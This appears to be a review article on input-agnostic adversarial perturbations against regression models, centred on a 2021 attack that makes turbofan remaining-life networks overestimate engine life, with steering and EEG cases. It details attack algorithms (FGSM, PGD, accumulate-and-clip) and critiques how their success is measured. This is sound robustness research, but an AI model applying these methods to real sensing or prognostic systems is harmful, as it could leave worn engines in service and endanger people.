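# Input-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks on Regression Models in Safety-Critical Sensing and Prognostics

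## Fixed perturbations and how their effect on a numerical prediction is measured

An input-agnostic adversarial attack on a regression model adds the same fixed change to every input to push the model's predictions away from the correct values. A regression model is any model that outputs a number, such as the software that estimates how many kilometres a car can travel before its tank or battery is empty. It calculates this range from the remaining fuel or charge and recent consumption. An error of two kilometres is harmless, but an overestimate of forty can leave a driver who relies on it stranded.

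In prognostics, which forecasts when machines will fail, the model often predicts a component's remaining useful life (RUL), the time or number of operating cycles left before it fails. Its input is usually a sliding window of the most recent sensor readings, which moves forward as new readings arrive. In sensing, the model may predict the distance to an obstacle or the steering angle that suits the road in a camera image. Engineers often build these models as neural networks, which can react strongly to certain small input changes that a person would not notice.

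### Small changes to an input

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model's output as wrong as possible. Its size is usually measured by the largest change to any single number in the input (the L∞ norm, or max norm), which may not exceed a perturbation budget, ε. If sensor readings run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 lets the attacker move each reading by up to one per cent of its range. The attacker can move all the readings at once, and most of the damage comes from this combined effect. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases the limit on sensor precision. A digital image with 8 bits per pixel discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a model should not respond to changes smaller than that.

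To find a damaging perturbation, an attacker who can inspect the model computes a gradient. This is a list that gives, for each number in the input, how fast the model's error J grows when that number rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper, keeps only the plus or minus sign of each entry and moves every input number by the full ε in the direction that increases the error:

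x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and resetting any entry that exceeds the budget to its limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final errors clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better.

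Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, applied FGSM and PGD to regression, using the squared difference between the prediction and the true value as the error. They compared one FGSM step of 0.1 with ten PGD steps of 0.025, keeping the total perturbation within the same limit of 0.1. Their data included simulated wear in a ship's gas turbine.

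In regression, the attacker often lacks the true value, and the obvious substitute is the model's own unperturbed prediction. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, pointed out that FGSM then fails, because the squared error at the clean input is zero and so is its gradient, which leaves no direction for the perturbation. They instead take the gradient at a random point nearby. An attacker who only wants a larger prediction can also follow the gradient of the prediction itself.

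### One perturbation for every input

FGSM and PGD, used this way, are per-input attacks. Each new input needs a new perturbation, so the attacker has to read the live data and compute while the system runs. A universal, or input-agnostic, perturbation removes both requirements. The attacker computes one fixed perturbation, U, in advance and adds it to every input.

The idea comes from image classification. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, started from U = 0 and went through 10,000 photographs one at a time. Whenever U failed to change a photograph's predicted label, they computed the smallest addition to U that would change it, added it, and trimmed the result to the budget, which was 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. They repeated this until U changed enough labels. On 50,000 new photographs, the fooling rate (the share whose predicted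 label changed) ranged from 77.8% to 93.7% across the six networks they attacked.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, timed per-input and universal attacks on three networks that predict a steering angle from a road image. One per-input attack, which searches for a perturbation by optimisation, added 0.10 to 0.24 seconds to each prediction. Its universal version changed the prediction time by less than 0.0001 seconds.

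Computing U still requires access to some model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the internals of the target model, while in a black-box attack the attacker does not. A common black-box approach is to compute U on a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker can inspect. The effect of that perturbation on the target model is called transfer.

Universal perturbations transferred considerably between image classifiers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that one computed for VGG-19 fooled each of the five other networks on more than 53% of images. Transfer was much weaker between steering networks, where perturbations with success rates above 96% on their own network fell below 10% on the others, except for one pairing that reached 30%. Deng and colleagues hypothesized that regression networks trained for the same task may learn quite different functions. Three networks and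 one dataset are too few to show whether regression models resist transfer in general.

### Where to draw the line

Successful attacks on a classifier are easy to count because the label either changes or stays the same, but regression has no such clear threshold. Balda and colleagues write that "there is no natural margin in regression tasks." Nguyen and Raff similarly note that any change in a regression model's input should be expected to change its output somewhat, so a changed prediction does not by itself show that an attack succeeded.

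An attack's effect can be measured without counting successes. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) defines an adversarial example as the point within the budget that makes the output deviate most, and reports the resulting average error. Calculating a fooling rate, however, requires a success threshold, which is the prediction error or shift above which the attack counts as successful.

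The choice of threshold has a large effect on the reported success rate. Deng and colleagues set theirs at 0.3, on a scale where steering runs from −1 to 1, for two reasons. When they drew a deviation of 0.3 onto a road image, the car clearly turned the wrong way. Also, the success rates of the strongest attacks stayed level for thresholds below 0.3, and those of all five attacks began to fall once the threshold reached 0.3. This threshold therefore gives the strong attacks close to their best score, and a higher one would have lowered that score with the same perturbations. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) reports success at four thresholds for each quantity it attacks, which is much more informative than a single figure.

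A threshold also has to measure from somewhere. One option is the shift from the clean prediction,

|f(x+U) − f(x)|,

where f(x) is the model's output for the unperturbed input x. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) defines an attack on a regression network by a minimum shift of this kind, and both of the steering studies just mentioned score their attacks the same way. The other option is the error against the true value y,

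|f(x+U) − y|.

The shift in a prediction is easy to confuse with its error against the true value. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics* (Basak, Rathore and colleagues, 2021) first defines its attack by the shift, then counts a success when the predicted life of an engine exceeds the true life by more than 10%.

Two hypothetical engines show how much the measures can differ. Both have 50 cycles left, so under a 10% rule any prediction above 55 cycles counts as a successful attack.

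- The model's clean prediction for the first engine is 56, and the perturbation raises it to 57. The attack scores a success with a shift of one cycle, on a prediction that was over the line already.
- For the second engine the clean prediction is 42 and the perturbed one is 52. The shift is ten cycles, and the prediction is now better than it was before.

The two measures differ by at most the model's clean error, |f(x) − y|, so the choice between them hardly matters for a very accurate model but can matter a lot for a mediocre one.

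In *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, Peng and Yang (2025) worked out how such measures relate in theory. They score an attack by the prediction's worst deviation from the true function, which leaves out the noise in observed outcomes. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) uses the squared form of this score and describes it as widely adopted. If the score is the absolute error, measuring against observed outcomes instead adds at most the average size of the noise. Once the noise is subtracted, adding the clean squared error to the worst squared shift in the prediction gives an equivalent measure up to a constant factor.

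Every measurement against the true value assumes that this value stays the same when the input changes. Nguyen and Raff state this assumption and concede that it is not strictly correct, since a house with slightly different features might have a slightly different price. The assumption is much safer for an attack on sensor data, because altering a temperature reading does not affect the engine itself.

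A threshold on single predictions does not measure how an error affects later predictions. Most of the studies above work offline, on recorded data, where a wrong steering angle has no effect on the next image. In a closed loop, the model's output changes its next input, because the car turns and the camera records a different piece of road. Small errors in one direction may then accumulate, or the model may correct them once the car has drifted, and an offline fooling rate cannot distinguish these cases.

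### The clean rate and the random-noise control

If the success threshold applies to the error against the true value, some predictions will exceed it without any attack. The share that do is called the clean rate, and it was above 20% for both models tested in the turbofan experiment by Basak and colleagues. A fooling rate reported without the clean rate therefore counts the model's own errors as effects of the attack.

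Work on classifiers has standard corrections for this. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) computes its success rate only over samples that the model classified correctly before the attack. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) divides accuracy under attack by clean accuracy and reports the relative loss. The same correction works for regression. Suppose the fooling rate is 65% and the clean rate is 30%. If every prediction that was already over the threshold stays over it, the attack has added 35 percentage points out of a possible 70, so it succeeded on half of the inputs that were not already over the threshold. If the threshold applies to the shift, the clean rate is zero because there is no shift without a perturbation.

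Ordinary error can also hide an attack. Peng and Yang proved that below a critical attack size, even worst-case perturbations leave the best achievable error at the same order of magnitude as with no attack. Above that size, the attack becomes the main source of error.

The second comparison is a random-noise control, which applies random changes of the same size as the attack to the same model's input. It shows whether the attack's effect depends on its direction or only on its size. Goodfellow and colleagues expected direction to matter because the changes in an attack aligned with the model all push the output the same way, while random changes mostly cancel. If each of n input numbers changes by ε and affects the output with strength m, the aligned attack shifts the output by εmn, while changes with random signs typically shift it by about εm√n. With 10,000 input numbers, the aligned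 attack shifts the output about 100 times as much.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared their universal perturbation with random vectors of the same overall length on one of their image networks. The universal perturbation fooled the network on 85% of images, compared with 10% for the random vectors. For an L∞ budget, a fair control sets each entry to +ε or −ε at random. Noise drawn uniformly between those limits is smaller on average, so using it as the control exaggerates the attack's advantage.

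Neither comparison makes budgets comparable between studies. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* observes that, to its authors' knowledge, researchers have chosen perturbation sizes arbitrarily for each dataset. An ε of 0.1 on standardised measurements can't be compared directly with an ε of 10 on pixel values, and "imperceptible" means little for pressure readings that people don't view.

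### Why one perturbation can work on many inputs

The derivation below illustrates how a single change that does not depend on the input can still have a meaningful effect on a prediction. It is original and does not come from a published study, but each step uses standard results.

A linear model, f(x) = w·x, multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Adding U to the input changes the output by w·U, which does not depend on x, so every perturbation of a linear model is universal. The strongest one within the budget is U = ε·sign(w), which shifts every prediction by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With weights (3, −2) and ε = 0.1, the perturbation (0.1, −0.1) raises the output by 0.5 for every input.

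A neural network is not linear, but over a small enough distance it behaves almost as if it were. Write ∇f(x) for the gradient of the prediction at input x. It plays the part of the weights there, so the shift is about ∇f(x)·U. Averaged over all inputs, the shift is E[∇f]·U, where E stands for the average. The best fixed perturbation follows the signs of the average gradient and achieves an average shift of

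ε‖E[∇f]‖₁.

A per-input attack follows the signs of each gradient separately and achieves

ε·E‖∇f‖₁.

The second expression is the first-order result from *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018), with the prediction in place of the training loss. The two expressions differ only in the order of operations. The one for the fixed attack averages the gradients before taking absolute values, so entries with opposite signs cancel, while the one for the per-input attack takes absolute values first. How much weaker the fixed attack is therefore depends on how far the gradients at different inputs agree in sign.

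Suppose there are only two inputs, A with gradient (2, 1) and B with gradient (2, −1), and a perturbation budget of 0.1. The average gradient is (2, 0) because the first components are equal and the second components cancel.

| Perturbation | Shift at A | Shift at B | Average shift | Inputs past a threshold of 0.15 | Inputs past a threshold of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-input: (0.1, 0.1) for A, (0.1, −0.1) for B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | both | both |
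| Fixed: (0.1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | both | neither |
| Fixed: (0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | A only | A only |

The best fixed perturbation achieves two thirds of the average effect of perturbations chosen separately for each input. Its second entry does not affect this average, so many perturbations tie for best, and the table lists two of them. Their fooling rates differ. At a threshold of 0.15, the first looks twice as good as the second, but at 0.25 the first looks useless. The choice of success threshold can therefore determine which of two perturbations with the same average effect a study calls better.

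At equal budgets, the ideal per-input attack does at least as well as a fixed perturbation, because it could always use that perturbation. Published results sometimes appear to contradict this. On Deng and colleagues' three steering networks, the universal version of the optimisation attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of images and the per-input version on 91.2% to 99.3%, but the budgets differed. The per-input version was designed to find the smallest perturbation that shifted the prediction by exactly 0.3, so the shift tended to land near the threshold and sometimes just short of it. On one road image, the per-input shift was 0.31, compared with 0.72 for the universal perturbation, which also distorted images more.

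The averages above measure shifts in one chosen direction, which suits an attacker who wants an engine to look healthier than it is. An attacker who accepts errors of either sign has more perturbations to choose from. For example, gradients of (2, 1) and (−2, −1) average to zero, yet the fixed perturbation (0.1, 0.1) moves one prediction up by 0.3 and the other down by 0.3. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, took this second approach with image classifiers. They stacked the linear approximations of one network layer for a batch of images and solved for the single perturbation that changes the layer's output most, in any direction. This calculation is closely related to principal component analysis. Using 64 images, they reached fooling rates of 44% to 60% on 50,000 others, depending on the network.

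How well gradients agree in a real network has to be measured. For many photographs, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the direction of the smallest change that would alter the network's label, and found that these directions are concentrated in a small part of the available space. A random direction drawn from the 100 most important dimensions fooled the network on nearly 38% of images, compared with 10% for ordinary random vectors. They argued that if the directions had been unrelated, the best universal perturbation would have needed to be about as large as random noise that has the same effect.

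The success of universal perturbations also varies with the task. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) tested them on classifiers that read changes in a Wi-Fi signal. At a fixed strength relative to the signal, the perturbations succeeded on about 45% of samples on average when the classifier recognised activities, but on 0.4% in one dataset and 5.5% in the other when it identified people. Requiring the perturbations to be physically realistic cut the success rate on activity recognition from 59% to 30% in one dataset and from 72% to 21% in the other.

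There is some reason to expect gradients to agree well across windows in prognostics. If hotter exhaust means a shorter remaining life at almost any point in an engine's history, the gradient entries for the exhaust temperature sensor keep the same sign from one window to the next. A bright pixel on the left of a road image has no such consistent relation to the steering angle. This is a guess from physics, and a particular network may have learned a different relationship.

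The linear approximation also predicts that doubling ε doubles the shift, as long as the approximation holds. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that for perturbations of finite size the neglected terms could in principle dominate, though in their experiments on image classifiers the linear term accounted for most of the effect. Mądry and colleagues found that the most damaging perturbations aligned less with the gradient as the budget grew. A bounded output also breaks this proportionality, since a steering angle already at its limit cannot move past it.

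The fooling rate can jump suddenly even in a linear model, where the shift in the prediction grows in proportion to ε. If ‖w‖₁ = 30 and an attack counts as successful when it shifts the prediction by more than 0.3, the fooling rate jumps from 0 to 100% as ε passes 0.01, while the average shift keeps rising in a straight line. In a neural network, the shift differs between inputs, so the fooling rate rises more gradually, but a steep rise is still not evidence that the error has suddenly grown.

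## Remaining life of aircraft engines: the 2021 turbofan experiment

Basak and colleagues presented their attack on engine prognostics at an IEEE conference in December 2021. To their knowledge, nobody had tried a universal perturbation on a regression model for time series before. Their perturbation, when added to windows of an aircraft engine's sensor readings, made two neural networks overestimate the engine's remaining life by more than 10% on over four fifths of the windows. In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) credit them with introducing the method to the prediction of remaining useful life, and reuse the attack to test newer defences.

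### The simulated engines and the two networks

The engines in this experiment are simulated with C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation), a NASA program that models a large turbofan jet engine. Saxena, Goebel and colleagues (2008) used it to simulate engine wear in *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*. Each engine starts with a random amount of wear, and its air flow and efficiency then decline exponentially until it fails. The rate of decline is also random, up to a fixed maximum.

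Basak and colleagues used the FD001 subset of this data. According to NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025), it has records for 100 training engines and 100 test engines, all running at sea level with the same fault, a deteriorating high-pressure compressor. Each operating cycle adds one row of noisy sensor readings. The training records run until failure, but the test records stop some time before it, and the model has to predict how many cycles remain.

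FD001 is the easiest of the four subsets. Ramasso and Saxena (2014), in *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset*, found that 22 of 40 publications had used it, which they attributed to its simplicity. They also note that its sensors show clear monotonic trends, so a given sensor tends to drift in one direction as the engine wears. This supports the earlier guess that gradients in prognostics mostly agree in sign from one window to the next. Basak and colleagues did not test their attack on the two harder subsets that mix six operating conditions, where a reading depends on flight conditions as well as wear.

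In FD001, the readings from seven of the 21 sensors never change. The model takes readings from the other 14, scaled to between 0 and 1. Each window covers 80 cycles, so the model receives 80 × 14 = 1,120 numbers at a time. Consecutive windows share 79 of their 80 cycles.

Both models are recurrent neural networks, which read the window one cycle at a time and carry forward a running summary of the earlier readings. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a separate memory alongside this summary. Learned gates, which work like adjustable valves, control how much of the memory the network erases, adds to and passes on at each cycle. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler design with two gates and no separate memory. It updates its summary h at cycle t by

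h_t = (1 − z_t) · h_{t−1} + z_t · h̃_t

Here h̃_t is a candidate for the new summary, computed from the latest readings and as much of the old summary as the reset gate allows. The update gate z_t, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the mix of the old summary and the candidate. After the last cycle, a final layer computes the predicted RUL from the summary.

Basak and colleagues took these trained networks from Mode and Hoque, who had already attacked them with per-input methods in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020). The LSTM has four layers of 100 units and the GRU has three. Mode's master's thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Enabled Industry 4.0 Prognostics* (2020), reports their root mean square error (RMSE, an average that weights large errors more heavily) on clean test data as 8.80 cycles for the LSTM and 7.62 for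 the GRU. Networks of this kind are still in use. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026) describes an LSTM with an RMSE of 13.28 on FD001.

### Why the attack pushes predictions upwards

If a model underestimates an engine's remaining life, the airline pays for maintenance it does not need yet. If the model overestimates it, a worn engine may stay in service until it fails. The scoring rule in NASA's *Prognostics Data Challenge*, a 2008 competition on data of the same type, reflects this difference by penalizing overestimates more. The penalty is e^(d/10) − 1 points for a prediction d cycles too high and e^(d/13) − 1 for one d cycles too low. For a 40-cycle error, that is 53.6 points if the prediction is too high and 20.7 if it is too low.

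For this reason, Basak and colleagues used only attacks that aim to raise the predicted remaining life. They chose a relative threshold, 10% above the true remaining life, because a small overestimate matters far more when an engine has few cycles left.

### Accumulate and clip

The aim is a single perturbation U, with no entry larger than ε = 0.01 in either direction, such that

f(X + U) > 1.1 · y

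for at least 99% of windows, where X is a window, y its true remaining life and f(X + U) the prediction under attack. The method adapts the image attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with the 10% overestimate in place of a changed label. It builds U up window by window.

1. Start with U = 0.
2. Take a window, add the current U to it and compute the prediction.
3. If the prediction is already more than 10% too high, leave U as it is and go on to the next window.
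4. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change along the gradient that lifts the prediction over the threshold.
5. Add this change to U, then clip the result by resetting any entry beyond ±0.01 to that limit.
6. After the last window, shuffle the windows and measure the fooling rate. Stop if it has reached 99% or if this was the third pass through the data (the third epoch). If not, start another pass.

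A made-up example shows how small a change each window requires. Suppose that moving any one of the 1,120 numbers across its full range raises the prediction by 3 cycles. The first window has 50 cycles left, so the threshold is 55, and the model predicts 48. Raising the prediction by the missing 7 cycles requires a change of 7 / (1,120 × 3) ≈ 0.002 in every number. With that change applied, the second window is still 15 cycles short, which adds about 0.0045. The third is still 20 cycles short and requires another 0.006, which would bring the total to 0.0125. Clipping limits the total to 0.01, so the third prediction rises by only about 12 of the 20 cycles and stays below the threshold.

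At the full budget, this U raises every prediction by 1,120 × 0.01 × 3 ≈ 34 cycles. Moving a single reading by 0.01 changes the prediction by only 0.03 cycles, so an engineer who checked the model one reading at a time would find nothing alarming.

Real gradients differ from window to window, so a change that helps with one window can undo progress on another. The result depends on the order of the windows, and Basak and colleagues note that shuffling them produces different perturbations for the same dataset.

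In step 4, the published algorithm sets the direction of the change using the gradient of the loss, which measures prediction error. If the loss is the squared error, following this gradient raises the prediction only when it is already above the true value. For an underestimated window, such as the first one in the example, increasing the loss lowers the prediction further, so the change has to go against the gradient to reach the threshold.

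### How much of the fooling rate comes from the attack

The first four columns below give the published results for ε = 0.01. The last column applies the earlier correction for the clean rate, which assumes that windows already over the threshold stay over it. This is likely when the perturbation pushes predictions upwards.

| Model attacked | Perturbation computed on | Fooling rate | Mean absolute percentage error | Success on windows not already over the threshold |
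|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | no attack | 28.41% | 14.66% | – |
| LSTM | LSTM | 86.86% | 48.33% | 82% |
| LSTM | GRU | 85.05% | 46.69% | 79% |
| GRU | no attack | 20.87% | 13.63% | – |
| GRU | GRU | 81.50% | 43.88% | 77% |
| GRU | LSTM | 81.27% | 44.15% | 76% |

About a third of the LSTM's fooling rate under attack comes from its ordinary prediction error. The attack itself still has a strong effect, since one fixed pattern raises the error above the threshold for roughly four out of five windows that were below it before the attack. The results do not support the abstract's broader claim that adding the perturbation to any input increases the error. Between 13% and 19% of windows stay below the threshold, and the perturbation may improve the prediction for a window whose remaining life the model had underestimated.

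The test windows are also less varied than one would expect from their number, because they overlap almost completely from one cycle to the next and come from only 100 engines, all with the same fault. Basak and colleagues do not state whether they computed U on the training or the test engines. If they used the test engines, the table shows how well a pattern can fit the windows it was built from. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoided this doubt in their image experiment by testing on new photographs.

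Both measures in the table are most sensitive to windows near failure. An overestimate of 10 cycles is a 100% error when 10 cycles remain and a 5% error when 200 remain. The success threshold also shrinks as failure approaches. With 20 cycles left, an overestimate of just over two cycles counts as a success, which is well within the ordinary error of both networks. If an otherwise perfect model overestimated remaining life by 6 cycles in every window, the fooling rate would be 100% for windows with fewer than 60 cycles left and zero for the rest.

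The relative threshold suits the danger that Basak and colleagues describe, but a mean percentage error of 48% could come from moderate errors late in life or very large ones early on. They don't report the average error in cycles, which would distinguish between these cases. Their plots show clear overestimates for most engines at the last recorded window, and for two engines over a longer stretch of their lives. The test records also stop before failure, so few windows come from engines with almost no life left.

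### Choosing the budget

Basak and colleagues varied ε on a logarithmic scale and plotted the fooling rate and percentage error for the LSTM and the GRU. Very small values of ε made almost no difference. Both measures then rose with ε in much the same way for the two networks. At large values, the attack was very effective, but the change became visible in plots of the sensor readings. The team chose an ε of 0.01 because the fooling rate was already high and the perturbed curves still looked like the originals.

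They therefore chose the budget after seeing its effect on the test data. This may exaggerate the result a little, but it can't explain a jump of nearly 60 percentage points. The logarithmic scale helps find the order of magnitude at which the attack begins to work. It is much less useful for checking whether the shift doubles when ε doubles, as it would under a linear approximation, and neither plotted measure is the shift itself.

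Looking at plots is also a weak test of whether an attack would go unnoticed. A monitoring program that compares sensors with one another or averages out their noise might detect a small offset that a person would miss.

### Would random changes have done the same?

Basak and colleagues report no random-noise control, but the direction of their perturbation probably matters. In the made-up example above, changes of ±0.01 with random signs would typically shift the prediction by only about one cycle, while the aligned pattern would shift it about √1,120 ≈ 33 times as much. The networks also learned from noisy readings, so they have to tolerate some random variation to make useful predictions.

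A stricter control would give each sensor one random sign for all 80 cycles, as if all 14 sensors were slightly miscalibrated. If the model responds to each sensor in the same direction throughout the window, the aligned pattern is only √14 ≈ 3.7 times as strong as this control. In the example, random calibration errors would typically shift the prediction by about 9 cycles, which would matter to a maintenance engineer even without an attacker.

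Mode's thesis describes a similar experiment that added noise to only three sensors from cycle 130 onwards, without using gradients. A constant change of 0.02% raised the GRU's RMSE from 5.36 to 35.38 cycles, and random changes of 0.01% to 0.05% raised it to 43.80. On one engine, the GRU and LSTM predictions jumped to around 200 cycles while the true remaining life was falling below 100.

These percentages are relative to the reading, not the sensor's range, so they can't be compared directly with a budget of 0.01. If a sensor ranges from 640 to 644, raising a reading by 0.05% shifts it by 8% of that range. Mode's changes may therefore have been several times larger than those of Basak and colleagues, though on fewer sensors. Mode's results show that crude offsets can ruin these predictions, but not that offsets of 0.01 would be enough.

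The networks probably react to patterns in U that real wear would not produce. If U only made each engine look slightly younger, even a network that tracked wear correctly would overestimate the remaining life, but a rough calculation suggests that this error would be far smaller than those measured. The calculation assumes an engine that lasts 200 cycles, with wear growing by 2% per cycle and every sensor rising smoothly from 0 to 1. Lowering all its readings by 0.01 makes it look about 5 cycles younger at cycle 80 and less than one cycle younger at cycle 180. Between those points, the resulting overestimate stays below 5% of the remaining life, or below 10% if noise takes up half of each sensor's range.

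### The same networks under per-input attack

An earlier experiment by Mode and Hoque gives some idea of how these networks respond to perturbations computed separately for each input. They used FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which works like PGD but starts from the unperturbed input. Besides the LSTM and the GRU, they attacked a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small learned filters along the window. They tested on the 37 engines with at least 150 recorded cycles, because longer records allow more accurate predictions. Without perturbations, the RMSE on these engines was 5.83 for the LSTM, 5.77 for the GRU and 7.92 for the CNN.

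Mode and Hoque mainly used a budget of 0.3. This is thirty times the universal attack's budget if both teams scaled the readings the same way, as their use of the same networks suggests. Mode and Hoque call their attack stealthy because the altered readings often stay within a sensor's normal limits, but a budget of 0.3 still allows every reading to move by almost a third of its range.

BIM increased prediction error more than FGSM on all three networks, even though it usually changes the readings less, because its 100 steps of 0.003 add up to the full 0.3 only where the gradient's sign never changes. Mode and Hoque report that BIM increased RMSE by 451% for the LSTM, 446% for the GRU and 394% for the CNN. Under FGSM, the increases were 234%, 194% and 231%, respectively.

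In Mode's thesis, all six increases are exactly 100 percentage points lower. In one of the two texts, the increase in the error was probably confused with the new error as a percentage of the old one. The LSTM's RMSE under BIM works out to about 32 cycles from the paper's percentage and about 26 from the thesis's.

Mode and Hoque also measured how the GRU's error grew with the budget. At ε = 1.2, its RMSE was 32.63 under FGSM and 53.67 under BIM. This budget is four times the earlier one, but the error under BIM only about doubled, whichever reported starting value is correct. The largest budgets have little practical meaning, because on a scale from 0 to 1 a change of 1.2 exceeds a sensor's whole range.

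These attacks did not specifically aim to raise or lower the predictions. On one engine, the CNN's prediction fell from 132 to 97 under FGSM and to 78 under BIM, which would lead to early maintenance. On another, the GRU's prediction stayed almost constant until cycle 104 under FGSM and cycle 129 under BIM, then began to fall. Mode and Hoque note that this is deceptive because a flat prediction suggests a healthy engine.

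The two experiments differ too much in budget, engines and error measure to compare the strength of their attacks directly. Basak and colleagues did not report running FGSM or BIM at ε = 0.01 on their own windows. Such a test would have shown how much less damage an attacker does by using one fixed pattern.

The universal attack takes less computation than BIM, although Basak and colleagues measured no running times. For every new window, BIM needs 100 gradient calculations, while the universal attack needs 1,120 additions. It is a separate question whether the pattern could be applied to a live sensor, where each reading passes through 80 different positions in the window.

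### An easy test of transfer

The universal perturbations remained almost as effective when Basak and colleagues transferred them between the two networks. Measured by the increase in the fooling rate, the GRU's perturbation was 97% as effective on the LSTM as the LSTM's own, and the LSTM's perturbation was over 99% as effective on the GRU as the GRU's own. The GRU's percentage error was even slightly higher under the LSTM's perturbation than under its own. This can happen because the algorithm does not maximize the error; it stops adjusting U for a window once the prediction for that window passes the threshold.

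Mode and Hoque's per-input perturbations also transferred, but lost more of their effect. The table gives the RMSE after transfer, first for FGSM and then for BIM.

| Perturbation computed on | Tested on the CNN | Tested on the LSTM | Tested on the GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | – | 17.76 / 28.45 | 12.23 / 24.12 |
| LSTM | 18.23 / 31.13 | – | 11.33 / 18.65 |
| GRU | 16.22 / 30.45 | 10.89 / 19.52 | – |

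BIM perturbations computed on the GRU raised the LSTM's RMSE to 19.52, compared with 26 or 32 for perturbations computed on the LSTM itself. A fixed pattern may transfer better because it has to work on many windows at once, so it relies on what those windows have in common. Two networks trained on the same data have probably learned these common features in similar ways. A per-input attack can also exploit quirks of one network at one window. Nobody has tested this explanation on these networks, and the difference in budgets may account for part of the gap.

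The transfer test was easy in any case, because both networks came from the same research group and were trained on data from the same 100 engines. They also take input windows of the same length and have similar recurrent designs, with layers of the same size. An attacker who builds a surrogate for an airline's private model would have to guess most of these details. Basak and colleagues suggest that attackers could use such surrogates, but they did not test a model from another source or one trained on other data.

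The CNN would have been a harder target because it reads 100 cycles at a time. An 80-cycle pattern does not cover that window, so the attacker would have to stretch the pattern or leave part of the input unchanged. The per-input results give no reason to assume that a different design would offer protection, since perturbations computed on the CNN damaged the LSTM more than those computed on the GRU did.

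## Live sensor streams: can a fixed pattern be delivered in real time?

Basak and colleagues argue that attackers could easily use a universal perturbation in real time, but their experiment did not test this claim, since it added the pattern to recorded windows. They reason that a fixed pattern removes the need for computing power and for knowledge of the current input. Their argument omits a third need, access to a point in the data path where the attacker can add the pattern. For a pattern that spans 80 cycles of readings, this need is the most restrictive of the three.

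### Computation and knowledge of the input

Precomputing a pattern saves computation during an attack, which matters more when the model makes predictions more often. A steering network receives a new image within a fraction of a second, so a slow per-input attack would fall behind. An aircraft engine adds one row of readings per operating cycle. If a cycle is a flight, an attacker has hours to calculate 100 gradients of a small recurrent network, which should take an ordinary computer seconds. Saving computation therefore matters very little in engine prognostics.

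A more important advantage is that the attacker doesn't have to know the input, as research on brain-computer interfaces shows. These systems turn an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, into commands for a device. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019) pointed out that per-input attacks on EEG come too late. The attacker has to collect a complete trial, the one or two seconds of signal being classified, before calculating the perturbation, and by then the trial is over. The researchers instead computed a template in advance, which an attacker could start adding as soon as a trial begins.

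On recorded data, the template reduced one network's accuracy at detecting whether a person was looking at a target image from 79% to 50%, which is chance level. These figures are averaged over the two classes. Random noise with the same maximum size left accuracy at 79%. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of security in neurotechnology, still makes the argument for using such templates in real time, noting that an attacker can compute the perturbation once offline and then add it continuously without observing any trial.

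Delivering the template is harder than computing it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lists four obstacles to real attacks on brain-computer interfaces. The attacker may have to compute a new perturbation for every trial, see the whole trial in advance, apply a different perturbation to each EEG channel, and know exactly when the trial starts. A fixed template removes only the first two obstacles.

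Liu and colleagues tried to remove the other two as well. When they added the same waveform to every channel, the attack became much weaker, and it had no effect on two of three networks that classify imagined movements. Short templates placed at random positions still worked, but less well as they got shorter or covered fewer channels. *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (2020) tested how delays affect a template in two types of brain-controlled speller. The template tolerated delays fairly well in the type that reads the brain's rhythmic response to a flickering light, but was sensitive to timing in the other.

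An engine monitor uses windows that overlap almost completely, rather than separate trials. Each window starts one cycle after the previous one, so a pattern aligned with one window is one cycle out of place in the next.

### One reading can carry only one change

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, describe this overlap problem and measure its effect. In the turbofan experiment, the reading from cycle 100 is the last row of the window that ends at cycle 100, then moves up one row each cycle and stays in the input until cycle 179. If an attacker raises this reading by 0.01 when the sensor takes it, it is 0.01 too high in all 80 windows, so the attacker cannot raise it for one window and lower it for the next.

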